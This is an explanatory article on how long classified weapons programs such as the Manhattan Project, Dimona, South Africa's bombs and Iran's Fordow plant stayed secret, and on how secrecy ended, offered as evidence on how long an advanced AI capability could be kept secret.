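# How long classified weapons programs stayed secret, and what that suggests for secret AI capabilities

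## What does it mean for a weapons program to stay secret?

A weapons program is secret when the government keeps its existence or details from outsiders. The program may build a weapon or a supporting system, such as a spy satellite or a codebreaking machine. Some of these secrets have lasted a few months and others several decades. They are the main historical evidence on how long a company or a government could keep an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) capability secret.

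Experts have disagreed about how long military secrets last. The military journalist Hanson Baldwin argued in 1946 that no military secret keeps for long. Vannevar Bush, who directed American military research in the Second World War, took the opposite view in 1948, citing the years of work on "pulse detection of submarines" that the United States had hidden. In 1970 a task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, thought classified information was unlikely to stay secure for five years and considered one year more realistic. All three opinions appear in *Security Classification of Information*, a handbook for classification officials that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a group that monitors government secrecy, keeps online. They are hard to compare because a secret can stay out of the newspapers long after a foreign intelligence service has learned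 it, and a project's existence can become known while the way the device works stays secret.

### The rules that keep a program hidden

Classification restricts information to people who hold a security clearance and need the information for their work. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, classification in the United States rests almost entirely on presidential orders, and the main exception is nuclear weapons information, which has its own statute. Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which is still in force, an official may mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on whether its release could cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. The official also sets an end date, ten years away by default and up to 25 for sensitive enough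 information. These rules don't guarantee that the information stays secret. The FAS handbook describes classification as a way to gain time.

A special access program adds stricter limits to the ordinary rules for secret or top secret information. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) reserves this treatment for cases where a statute requires it, or where the threat to the information is exceptional and the ordinary rules look insufficient. People need more than a clearance to join. Under the department's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025), someone already in the program must request access for a newcomer, and a designated official then approves or rejects the request. Some programs also cap the number of places, so a new engineer may have to wait for someone else to leave.

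An unacknowledged program, often called a black program, is one whose existence the government does not admit. Under the Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024), nobody without access may receive confirmation that such a program exists. Outsiders may learn that an acknowledged program exists, though its technologies, materials and techniques stay classified. Hiding a program's existence requires secrecy about more than the weapon itself. The Department of Defense's *DoD 5220.22-M-Sup 1* (1995), a set of rules for contractors, extended this secrecy to logistics and operations, and it had a separate term for unclassified facts that could indirectly reveal the program.

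Silence cannot hide a guarded building or a few hundred engineers who will not discuss their jobs, so some programs use cover stories, which are false but plausible explanations for what outsiders can see. In 1992 FAS's *Cover Stories* quoted a draft Pentagon rule that allowed contractors on unacknowledged programs to use them, provided the stories were believable and disclosed nothing about the true nature of the contract. The same bulletin described the "Hello Line", a telephone that staff on certain programs had to answer with a greeting and never with the company's name. FAS complained that such a policy casts doubt on everything the Pentagon tells the public. Cover stories also make historians' work harder, because an early press report that got a program wrong may have repeated one.

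### What a government hides, and from whom

A weapons program can hide its existence, purpose, performance and design, and it can lose each of these secrets separately. Outsiders may know that a large project is under way at a desert base without knowing whether it concerns aircraft or missiles. Performance covers how far, how fast or how accurately the system works, and design covers how to build one. The 1995 contractor rules allowed programs to have unclassified two-word nicknames, so an outsider could see a program's name on a document without learning its purpose.

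A weapon's performance tends to become known before its design. According to the FAS handbook, once a weapon is in service, an adversary can usually watch it operate and infer a good deal about it. Technical information can stay useful, and classified, for much longer. The handbook cites uranium isotope separation and nuclear weapon design, where some information had already been classified for more than 40 years, although the whole world knew the weapons existed.

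It matters just as much whom a program is kept secret from. For most weapons programs, the most important audience is a rival's intelligence service, because a rival that knows what is coming can prepare countermeasures. Department of Defense policy favors sharing special access information with friendly governments where practical, but normally only the secretary or deputy secretary may approve a disclosure, and each request must state how many people on the receiving side will get the information. Very few legislators are told about "waived" programs, the most restricted category. FAS put the number at eight senior members of the congressional defense committees. The press and the public are often the last to learn of a program. A hostile government may therefore know about a program while the taxpayers who fund it, and most of their representatives, have never heard of it.

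### Measuring how long a secret lasted

Concealment duration is the time from a program's start to a stated event. The start is the date on which a government commits people or money to the project, which is usually earlier than the date on which anything works. Three events can close the interval:

- First knowledge by a rival is the earliest date on which a rival state has reliable information that the program exists. It is the hardest date to fix, because the rival has every reason to hide what it knows, and the evidence may surface only decades later in an archive or a spy trial.
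- The first credible public report is the earliest publication that describes the program correctly and on evidence. Rumors and planted stories do not count.
- Official acknowledgement is the government's public admission that the program exists. It may leave the performance and the design secret.

Exposure is the more general word for the moment when a named audience learns of the secret, by any route. A program that is still hidden has no exposure date, so any list of known cases leaves out the best-kept secrets, and statistics based on the list need to account for that omission.

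Exclusive possession lasts from when a capability first works until someone other than the original holder has it too, whether or not others know of it before then. If a rival hears about a new aircraft in its first year but needs fifteen more to build one, exclusive possession far outlasts the secret. It can also end before the secret does, as when two governments have the same codebreaking method and each believes it is the only one.

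These measures can differ widely. Suppose the United States starts an invented program, Gray Heron, to build a reconnaissance drone that radar can barely detect, and does not acknowledge that the program exists.

| Date | Event | Years since start |
|---|---|---|
| January 2000 | The Pentagon funds the program | 0 |
| January 2001 | An employee of a supplier tells a rival's intelligence service that the program exists | 1 |
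| January 2004 | The first drone flies successfully | 4 |
| January 2006 | A magazine publishes photographs and an accurate account | 6 |
| January 2009 | A drone crashes abroad and the rival examines the wreck | 9 |
| January 2012 | The Pentagon acknowledges the program | 12 |
| January 2015 | The rival flies an equivalent drone | 15 |

How long a program stayed secret depends on whom it was kept from and which facts about it are meant. The Pentagon did not acknowledge Gray Heron for 12 years, but the magazine's editor would say that the secret lasted 6 years, and a retired officer of the rival service would say 1. Somebody interested only in the drone's performance might count the 9 years until the crash. Exclusive possession lasted 11 years, from 2004 to 2015, and the rival knew throughout that the program existed.

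The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison. Suppose the rival and the public both discover a second invented program in its fourth year. That program stayed secret from the public for less time than Gray Heron, 4 years against 6, but it stayed secret from the rival four times as long, which is the measure that matters most in a war.

### The ways secrecy ends

The FAS handbook groups the endings under independent discovery, inadvertent disclosure, deliberate disclosure without permission, and authorized release. Historical cases are easier to sort with a finer list:

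- Operational use: the holder deploys the system where opponents can see it or feel its effects.
- Accident: a crash, an explosion or a lost device puts hardware or witnesses beyond the holder's control.
- Budget trail: spending, contracts or construction lead outsiders to a project too large to disguise.
- Leak: an insider tells the press or the public without permission, or lets something slip.
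- Espionage: a rival recruits an insider or steals the information.
- Outside detection: observers with no inside source pick up physical signs, such as test flights, radio signals or fallout.
- Independent rediscovery: an outsider reaches the same result without access to the secret.
- Deliberate acknowledgement: the government decides to reveal the program.

These endings reach different audiences. Espionage typically informs only one rival, and the holder may guard the secret for years without realizing that the rival has it. Independent rediscovery ends exclusive possession, but the public learns nothing if the second discoverer also keeps quiet. An accident on home soil can alert the local newspaper before any foreign intelligence service. Several endings often overlap in a single case. Espionage revealed Gray Heron's existence, an accident revealed its performance, and the acknowledgement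 in 2012 mostly confirmed what a magazine had printed six years before.

Leaks and espionage both depend on how many people know the secret. In the FAS handbook's model, the chance that an unauthorized disclosure reaches an adversary rises in direct proportion to that number. The risk of someone overhearing careless talk between colleagues appears to grow faster, with roughly the square of the headcount, because it depends on the number of pairs of people who could talk. Doubling a program's staff from 500 to 1,000 would, on this model, double the risk from spies and quadruple the risk from overheard talk. Several of the model's inputs are rough estimates, so it is better at finding weak points than at predicting when a secret will get out. John Foster, a former head of Pentagon research, told Congress in 1974 that there could be "no magic formula" for how long a piece of equipment should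 stay classified, because technology, politics and the enemy's intelligence work all affect the answer.

### Why declassification dates mislead

The date a government releases its files on a weapons program is a poor measure of when the program stopped being secret. The date is official and easy to look up, but it mainly reflects the release rules.

Classified US records of permanent historical value are automatically declassified after 25 years unless an agency has an approved exemption, a rule that the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises US classification, restated in August 2026 (ISOO, 2026). Special access programs have an exemption. Under the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program (SAP) Security Manual* (2013), a document dated after January 1, 1982 stays classified until the last day of the 40th year after its date, and officials can then apply for a further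 extension. The 2025 rewrite of the manual replaced other volumes but did not cancel the one containing this rule. The National Archives' *Exemptions from Automatic Declassification* describes this type of exemption as a delay, so the files should open eventually, but 40 years is the normal minimum.

Declassification deadlines are counted from the date of each document, regardless of what is already public. Under Executive Order 13526, an unauthorized disclosure does not automatically declassify anything, so a drawing can remain legally secret even after rivals have copied it and newspapers have printed it. Ending a program does not necessarily lift the protection either, because Department of Defense rules allow for terminated programs whose documents still need special access controls. Some declassification dates are plainly administrative. The same rules gave all special access documents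 from before 1982 a single date, December 31, 2021, which meant a wait of 40 years for a memo from 1981 and 59 years for one from 1962.

The general rules for declassification have also changed from president to president. According to the FAS handbook, Kennedy's 1961 order automatically declassified some information after 12 years, Carter's 1978 order made 6 years the norm, and Reagan's 1982 order dropped fixed limits. Identical secrets from 1979 and 1983 could therefore have very different declassification dates, even if both were kept equally well.

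Paperwork also delays declassification. The Knight First Amendment Institute blames decades-long delays largely on referrals. The National Archives cannot declassify another agency's records on its own authority, so it must send them back to that agency, which may refer parts of a file to several others. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reported that the Pentagon has a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages. In an extreme case, the Army released an April 1917 intelligence report in 1992, after FAS had asked for it. The report, which included a diagram of a hollow key for carrying messages, had stayed classified for 75 years, and FAS could find no official willing to defend the delay.

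Gray Heron's founding documents, dated 2000, would be due for release on December 31, 2040. That would be almost 29 years after the Pentagon acknowledged the drone and almost 40 years after the rival learned of it.

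## How long was the Manhattan Project hidden, and from whom?

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War with British and Canadian help, stayed secret from the public for about three years. In March 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush to go ahead with the bomb on condition of "absolute secrecy", and in August the Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District to run the project. The nuclear historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *Documents from Restricted Data* that officials came to read Roosevelt's condition as an order to hide the project's existence. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, that secrecy ended on August 6, 1945, when President Harry Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima. An official technical history, the Smyth Report, followed on August 12.

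The Soviet Union, an ally at the time, knew of the work before the Army took it over.

| Audience | What it learned | Date | Time since August 1942 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet intelligence | Britain and the United States were working on a fission weapon | Second half of 1941 | About a year before |
| Three House leaders | Purpose, cost and likely power of the bomb | February 1944 | 18 months |
| Four senators | The same | June 1944 | 22 months |
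| Harry Truman | The nature of the project, after he became president | April 1945 | 32 months |
| The public and Japan | The bomb existed and worked | August 6, 1945 | 36 months |
| Anyone who could read English | The general science and organization behind it | August 12, 1945 | 36 months |

The secret lasted longer if counted from June 1940, when a government committee on uranium was already working under military secrecy rules. By that count, it stayed hidden from the public for five years and from Soviet intelligence for a little over one.

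### What the Soviet Union learned, and when

According to Högselius and Klüppelberg, Moscow learned from intelligence sources shortly after the German invasion of June 1941 that Britain and the United States were launching massive efforts to build a fission weapon. Until then, Moscow had assumed that nobody could build one in the foreseeable future.

Much of this early information came through Britain. The Wilson Center's *Yellow Notebook No.1* translates some of the notes that Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer, later took from the Soviet files. In these notes, Moscow guesses that the substance in question is uranium-235, the rare form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and asks for a check through "Liszt", the code name of John Cairncross. He was one of the Cambridge spies, a group of well-placed Britons who worked for Soviet intelligence. A report of December 17, 1941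 stated that two American scientists, Urey and Pegram, had visited Britain the month before in connection with uranium-235, but Cairncross couldn't find out why they had come.

Soviet leaders were slow to act on the intelligence they had. According to Cook's *Radioactive Leak*, the secret police chief Lavrenti Beria suspected that the 1941 reports were a ploy to lure the country into a costly scientific dead end. Stalin started only a small program, in late 1942 or early 1943. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led it, had to plead with Beria for more support, and pointed to the "colossal development" of uranium work abroad.

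The detailed secrets came from people inside the project. Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who had taken refuge in Britain. Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* dates his first meetings with a Soviet handler to 1941. He joined the American project in 1943 with the British team and met his Soviet contact in New York five times within a few months. He later moved to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb. Theodore Hall, a Harvard graduate who also worked on the project, was 19 when he offered his help to a Soviet representative in New York in 1944. He did so because he did not want the Soviet Union to face nuclear blackmail after the war.

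*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay based on decrypted Soviet cables, Vassiliev's notes and the work of historians, sets out what these two and others delivered:

- Fuchs and Hall both described ways of separating uranium-235 from ordinary uranium. The information appears in cables of April 10 and May 26, 1945.
- Two separate spies supplied the design of the implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it sustains a chain reaction. The United States dropped this type on Nagasaki.
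- Russell McNutt provided plant designs for Oak Ridge, the site in Tennessee that enriched uranium.
- Alan Nunn May gave data on a Canadian reactor and 162 micrograms of uranium-235.
- David Greenglass, an Army sergeant at Los Alamos, handed over part of a bomb's triggering mechanism.

The whole haul came to about 10,000 pages of technical material.

American agents caught some spies. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history, they broke up a group at Berkeley in 1943 that was passing information to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. In 1944 they found another leak at the Chicago laboratory, after considerable technical information had already reached the Soviet consulate in New York. They did not find the spies at Los Alamos until after the war, and investigators identified Fuchs only in 1949, from decrypted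 cables. The project's internal history, written in 1944, concluded that prompt action had kept any substantial amount of information from getting out. Aftergood (2014), in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, points out that this was wrong. The United States therefore spent several years guarding secrets without knowing that Moscow already had them.

### The missing papers

Georgy Flerov worked out that a secret project existed without help from a spy. American physicists had begun to withhold papers on uranium fission in 1940, after the National Research Council set up a committee to persuade them to do so. The discoverers of plutonium sent two letters to the *Physical Review*, but Bernstein recounts in *Secrets* that the details stayed unpublished until after the war.

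Flerov was a Soviet physicist who had co-discovered spontaneous fission in 1940. In 1942, while serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, he noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons, and he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb program. Soviet intelligence had already been receiving reports for months, so Flerov didn't uncover the secret on his own, but his reasoning gave Moscow a second line of evidence, one that no foreign agent could have planted.

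Others made similar deductions. In January 1945, seven Indian scientists on an exchange visit to the United States asked to tour the uranium plant in Tennessee. Wellerstein found memos showing that alarmed security officers looked for a leak. The annoyed visitors insisted that any technical person could have worked it out.

### Keeping the workers in the dark

The project employed far too many people to trust them all with its purpose. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* puts the peak workforce at nearly 129,000, including military personnel. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, found a figure of 125,310 in a once-secret report on the contractors' staff. The total over the whole project was higher because of turnover. At Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, a fifth of the construction workers left in an average month.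 Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people, roughly one American in 250, had worked on the bomb by the end of the war. Los Alamos, where the design work took place, had a couple of thousand employees at most.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, called the compartmentalization of knowledge, a strict form of need-to-know, "the very heart of security". According to the counterintelligence history, the Army divided plant blueprints so that no one person saw much of the whole, and suppliers could not make and assemble a piece of equipment in the same place. Plant managers spread orders for raw materials among several firms so that nobody could guess the use from the quantity. Plutonium was called "94" and Los Alamos was called "Site Y". Most workers did not know what their plant produced, and officials at the electromagnetic plant in Oak Ridge gave workers there a cover story about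 the process.

The secrecy extended to the project's own paperwork. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, known as the Smyth Report, warned that wartime records often left out plutonium's importance and even the bomb itself.

Scientists complained that the security rules slowed them down. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that compartmentalization had delayed the recognition that uranium-235 could be produced in bomb quantities, and that the country could have had it 18 months earlier. Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, partly because of the security policy. Groves disagreed, saying compartmentalization made people "stick to their knitting". Szilard's estimate comes from a committed critic, but even James Franck, a physicist who conceded that the Army had to be strict, spoke of a "stiff price" in wasted talent and time.

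### Asking Congress to pay for a secret

For the first year and a half, the War Department paid for the bomb with money Congress had approved for other purposes, mainly for the Army Corps of Engineers. That stopped working when project leaders estimated they would need at least $600 million for fiscal year 1945. On February 18, 1944, Bush, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and General George Marshall briefed House Speaker Sam Rayburn and the two House party leaders. Four senators heard the same briefing in June. One of them was invited by telephone an hour beforehand and instructed not to tell even his own staff where he was going. The *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson, interviewed in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, traced how the leaders then put $800 million into a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". She found no sign in the floor debates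 that anyone asked what it meant.

The secret nearly got out anyway. Rayburn later recalled seeing one of the briefed congressmen talking to a reporter and looking guilty. Rayburn took the reporter aside and said that a good American would not write about it, and the reporter didn't.

By early 1945 Congress was becoming harder to put off. Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican who often investigated military waste, wrote to Stimson that scientists had sold the president on "breaking down the atom". He had heard that a barrel of the material "would destroy Berlin and keep it burning for a year". Engel thought the rumors far-fetched and threatened to raise them on the House floor.

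Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson described the meeting that followed in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945). He scolded Engel for dictating such a letter to a stenographer, and told the congressmen that he did not know the nature of the project. A House subcommittee had just learned that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far. Patterson noted a "growing restlessness" among members, who could see the size of the project but get no official explanation. He recommended giving Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads and housing, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being". In May, Engel and four colleagues finally spent two days at Oak Ridge.

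Wellerstein explains that the project's leaders worried so much about Congress because it could have cut their funding or forced a public debate, whereas German knowledge of the bomb project probably could not have stopped it. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* goes further and argues that the leaders prioritized avoiding political oversight over preventing espionage.

### Censorship, slips and loose talk

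The wartime press censored itself. The Office of Censorship, a federal agency, sent editors lists of subjects to avoid, and those who ignored them risked a stern rebuke but no fine. On June 28, 1943, its director, Byron Price, asked the media not to mention atomic energy, atom smashing, uranium, plutonium and related terms. The request went to 2,000 daily newspapers, 11,000 weeklies and every radio station, according to the New York Review of Science Fiction's *Beyond "Deadline"* (2017). Groves had at first resisted the request, fearing it might do more harm than good. His staff read some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for anything revealing. Local papers near Oak Ridge and Hanford could still print some news about the sites, because the censors thought total silence about thousands of new arrivals would attract more attention.

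Some stories got past the censors. In late 1943 a *Washington Post* columnist mentioned a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington State, and the wire services picked up the item. Around the same time, several Tennessee papers quoted the head of the state's draft board as saying that the Clinton Engineer Works, the Army's name for the Oak Ridge site, was secretly producing a weapon that might end the war. The censors had both stories withdrawn before they spread widely.

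Wellerstein (2013), in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*, ranks an article in the *Cleveland Press* of March 13, 1944 as the worst leak. The columnist John Raper wrote it after a vacation in New Mexico and described a "forbidden city" there. He named Los Alamos, put its population at 5,000 to 6,000, identified the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as its head, and passed on local reports of huge explosions. He also repeated a theory that Oppenheimer was building a beam to stop the engines of German aircraft. Groves blocked any follow-up and considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that Raper was in his sixties.

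Ordinary indiscretion was much more common than espionage. FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) draws on a newly declassified volume of the project's official history. From September 1943, security officers investigated more than 1,500 cases of loose talk or leaked information and about 100 suspected cases of espionage. They also took corrective action over more than 1,200 violations of the rules for classified material. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental. In one case, Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny amounts of uranium-235, and agents traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

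The 1,500 cases are hard to interpret. They show that people talked constantly, but that almost none of the talk combined into an account the public could recognize. The investigators were good at finding careless people but missed Fuchs and Hall, who were careful.

### What the Smyth Report gave away

Truman's announcement revealed the most useful fact, that an atomic bomb could work. The Smyth Report added an outline of how the Americans had built one. Groves had commissioned the report from the physicist Henry Smyth in 1944. On August 2, 1945, four days before Hiroshima, officials including Groves, Stimson and the Harvard president James Conant were still arguing over whether to release it, and British representatives strongly opposed publication. Truman approved its release after the United States had dropped both bombs.

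Supporters of release thought that citizens of a democracy should know about nuclear weapons and that the Soviets would soon learn most of the contents anyway. They also expected a flood of disclosures from journalists and former employees. A single approved account would show everyone what they could and could not discuss. Groves made sure it left out the most technical secrets.

Soviet engineers found plenty to use in what remained of the report. The historian Michael Gordin, whom *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes at length, describes it as a guide to methods of separating uranium, a checklist of problems to solve and a primer for the thousands of engineers and workers newly drafted into the program. It also showed the scale of the effort, and its omissions hinted at which approaches had failed. Gordin thinks that Groves's critics, who worried more about revealing the general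 outline than the technical details, "were more right than wrong". Spies supplied some of the information that Groves had withheld.

### How much time did the spies save?

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, ending the American monopoly four years after the first American test. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* estimates that the Soviets could have built a bomb "within a few years" without spying, and that it sped them up slightly, though the gain may have mattered strategically. Wellerstein, in an interview with D'Agostino (2021), said that the Soviets used Fuchs's data as a goal, a check on their results, and a way to coordinate their investigations, rather than as a finished blueprint.

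Estimates of how much the spies helped vary because historians disagree about what was holding the Soviet program back. If the main obstacle was designing the bomb, the spies mattered a great deal. The Western Allies had cornered the world's high-quality uranium ore, which made a uranium bomb slow and expensive for Moscow, and the stolen implosion design made a plutonium bomb possible sooner. Getting the design from two sources also reassured scientists who had reason to expect execution if the first test failed. If the main obstacle was producing the nuclear material, the spies mattered less, because the Soviets still had to build the reactors and factories. The dates favor this second view, since Moscow had detailed information in 1945 and still needed four years. But some of the stolen material also concerned production, and nobody can cleanly separate its effect from that of the Smyth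 Report, which the same engineers were reading.

### Does the project prove that big secrets can be kept?

Within days of Hiroshima, the *New York Times* quoted the head of wartime censorship calling the bomb the "best-kept single secret of the war". History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* contrasts this with Wellerstein's view that the Army's work on an atomic super-weapon was something of an open secret in Washington.

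The Manhattan Project's secrecy partly worked. Half a million people worked on the bomb without the general public finding out. American counterintelligence uncovered no wartime espionage against the project by Germany or Japan, the secrecy's original targets. Wellerstein attributes this success partly to luck, since the Axis powers seem to have drawn no conclusions from the clues in print.

The project is much weaker evidence that a government can hide something this large from a capable rival that is looking for it, because the Soviet Union was such a rival and found out almost at once.

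The conditions were also unusual. Editors, congressional leaders and most of the workers cooperated because the country was at war. Martin and Halina observe in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that the war allowed the government to enlist almost everyone with the relevant talents, which left few outside experts to notice the project and write about it. Bush had seen the value of this in February 1942, when he suggested that the government might bring "practically every physicist in the country" with knowledge of the subject under its control if the work came close to practical results.

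Above all, the secret had to last only until the bomb was ready. The project's leaders expected to use the weapon and commissioned the official history a year before they used it. The United States therefore needed the secret for three years, and nobody knows whether it would have survived ten. Patterson's memorandum suggests that it was already under strain in February 1945, when the country was still at war and he was hoping that a table of housing costs would keep one congressman quiet for a few more months.

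## How long did other governments hide nuclear and biological weapons programs?

Most governments that sought nuclear weapons after 1945 had to hide the work in peacetime, without the cooperation from newspaper editors and congressmen that had helped keep the Manhattan Project secret. Foreign intelligence services usually found these governments' sites within a few years, often before the public did. They took much longer to learn what a site was for or how many weapons it had produced.

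The table gives the main dates for eight cases. The detection dates are the earliest now known.

| Program | Start | First foreign detection | Public exposure | Admission | Route of public exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb | Late 1942 or early 1943 | Project by 1946; test on September 3, 1949 | September 23, 1949 | September 25, 1949 (the bomb, but not the test) | Outside detection of fallout |
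| Israel's Dimona reactor | Decision in 1955, digging by 1958 | Late 1960 | December 1960 | Reactor in December 1960; weapons never | Leaks from US officials |
| South Africa's bombs | 1974 | July 1977 (test site) | August 1977 (test site); March 1993 (bombs) | March 24, 1993 | Satellite photographs, then deliberate acknowledgement |
| Iraq's secret enrichment plants | About 1982 | Suspicions in the 1980s; main plants in 1991 | Mid-1991 | July 1991 (enrichment only) | Defeat in war, a defector and inspectors |
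| Iran's Natanz plant | About 2000 | By 2001 | August 14, 2002 | February 2003 | Exiled opposition group |
| Iran's Fordow plant | By 2006 (Iran says 2007) | Some years before 2009 | September 25, 2009 | September 21, 2009 (letter to inspectors) | Announcement by three Western leaders |
| Syria's reactor | About 2001 | Building by 2005; purpose in spring 2007 | Autumn 2007; official US briefing in April 2008 | None under the Assad government | Espionage and an Israeli air strike |
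| North Korea's Yongbyon centrifuge plant | April 2009, by its own account | Enrichment effort by 2002; date for this plant unknown | November 2010 | November 2010 | Deliberate display to American visitors |

The sites and plants stayed out of public view for periods ranging from about 18 months in North Korea to nine years in Iraq. South Africa went 19 years without admitting to the program that produced its finished bombs. The figures for Natanz, Fordow and Yongbyon are short partly because each starts with the construction of a single plant. All three plants enrich uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235, and Iran and North Korea had begun such work long before building them. Hansen (2011), in *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation*, writes that Iran hid sensitive nuclear activities from international inspectors for nearly two decades.

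### The Soviet bomb: a known project with an unknown date

American intelligence knew soon after World War II that the Soviet Union was working on an atomic bomb, and by October 1946 it was estimating when the first one would be ready. On September 20, 1949, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, although the Soviets had exploded their first bomb three weeks earlier and an American aircraft had already collected some of the fallout over the North Pacific. Truman announced the test on September 23.

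Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* describes how Moscow kept foreigners from following its nuclear progress. It put the most important plants and laboratories in ten closed cities that did not appear on any map. Kurchatov, the program's scientific director, asked Beria to move the first plutonium complex to a lake in the Urals, because cooling towers at the original site would have given off telltale clouds of steam. In response to an objection that enemy pilots could use the lake as a landmark, he said the area had many lakes of similar shape.

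The Soviet Union had to keep the people who built its nuclear sites from talking. Prisoners from at least 15 labor camps worked on the sites, and the security police avoided sending anyone with less than three years left to serve. Afterward the prisoners finished their sentences in the remote camps of Vorkuta. Inside the plants, workers packed plutonium into boxes without knowing how much was in them. The weak point was the German and Austrian scientists whom the Soviet Union had recruited after the war and eventually had to send home. Moscow kept them away from weapons work and made them wait two years before leaving. Even so, Bukharin credits the Germans with much of the West's first information on the program's sites, leading figures and technical direction.

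### Dimona: found during construction, never admitted

Israel began building a reactor near the desert town of Dimona in the late 1950s, with French help. A reactor of this kind turns some of its uranium fuel into plutonium, which a separate plant can extract for bombs. The historians Avner Cohen and Bill Burr, quoted in the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*, date the American discovery to the last months of 1960. By then more than five years had passed since Israel's secret decision to start the project, more than three since its agreement with France, and at least two since the digging began. They call the late discovery an intelligence breakdown and argue that if the United States had found out a year or two earlier, it might have pressed the foreign suppliers, France and Norway, into ending the project.

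Hansen gives the analysts more credit, saying that US intelligence was convinced by the late 1950s that Israel had a secret weapons program, and that the CIA had learned of Norway's sale of heavy water, a material used in some reactors. Both accounts could be right if analysts suspected Israel's aims before they identified the Dimona site. Cohen and Burr's date for the site is more reliable because it comes from declassified documents about Dimona.

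Israeli officials first told the Americans that the Dimona complex was a textile plant. After newspapers reported on it in December 1960, Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion told parliament that it was a research reactor for peaceful purposes. President Kennedy asked for two inspections a year. Israel limited how often the inspectors came and how long they stayed, and the inspectors never established what the site was for.

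After that, the main secret was the size of the arsenal. In 1974 the US estimated that Israel already had 10 to 20 weapons, and in the 1980s the estimate rose to 20–30. On October 5, 1986, London's *Sunday Times* published photographs and an account from Mordechai Vanunu, a former Dimona technician, which pointed to 100 to 200. Hansen concludes that the Americans had underestimated the program. However, later estimates by outside experts are often nearer 90, so Vanunu's evidence may have led to an overestimate.

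Other intelligence services knew less. As late as 1985, West German intelligence could cite only press reports that Israel had working nuclear weapons. East German intelligence found that its best sources on this were its spies in the West German government.

Israel still does not admit to having nuclear weapons, 40 years after Vanunu's photographs exposed its program, partly because no powerful government insisted on an admission. According to a CIA article on the role of intelligence, American policymakers concluded, rightly or wrongly, that they had no strong means of blocking the program once it was fully under way.

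### South Africa: six bombs that came and went unseen

In July 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. The Soviet Union told the United States in early August, American satellite images confirmed the find, and newspapers reported it within days. South Africa denied that it planned a test and, under pressure from several governments, abandoned the preparations. Outsiders had discovered the program only three years after it began.

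South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs during the 1980s and began dismantling them in July 1990. A year later it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most of the world's states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, without disclosing that it had built any. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the bombs in March 1993, after South Africa had dismantled them.

The program was small, with a total staff of about 1,000 and no more than 300 at any one time, according to the National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*. Thousands more probably worked in uranium mining, conversion and enrichment, which were not secret and provided cover for the weapons work. The Manhattan Project needed about 400 times as many people at once, although it also had to invent the technology.

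One other possible clue came in September 1979, when an American satellite recorded a double flash over the southern oceans, of the kind a nuclear explosion makes. Some analysts suspected a test by South Africa or Israel. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) still describes the evidence as mixed, so a test may have stayed secret for 47 years, or there may have been no test.

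Even after the confession, it was hard to prove that South Africa had declared everything. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for its member states, received the program's full history and a list of the people involved. Its inspectors recalculated the enrichment plant's output day by day from the original records. Their result matched the declared stock to within about 5 percent, or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which the IAEA counts as enough for one bomb.

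### Fordow: a secret with two sets of keepers

Fordow is an enrichment plant that Iran built inside a mountain near Qom. On September 21, 2009, Iran told the IAEA in a letter that it was building a new plant. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France publicly revealed the site, and American officials said they had been watching it for several years. The hall had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. That was far too few to fuel a power station but enough to make material for a bomb. Iran said the plant was peaceful and that it had declared it early enough.

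Western governments therefore knew about Fordow for part of the time Iran was trying to keep it secret, and they hid that knowledge from Iran and everyone else. The timing of its public exposure in 2009 depended more on when those governments chose to speak than on how well Iran had hidden it. US intelligence was also monitoring the construction of Natanz, Iran's first large enrichment plant, in 2001, but an exiled opposition group, rather than a Western government, revealed that site in August 2002.

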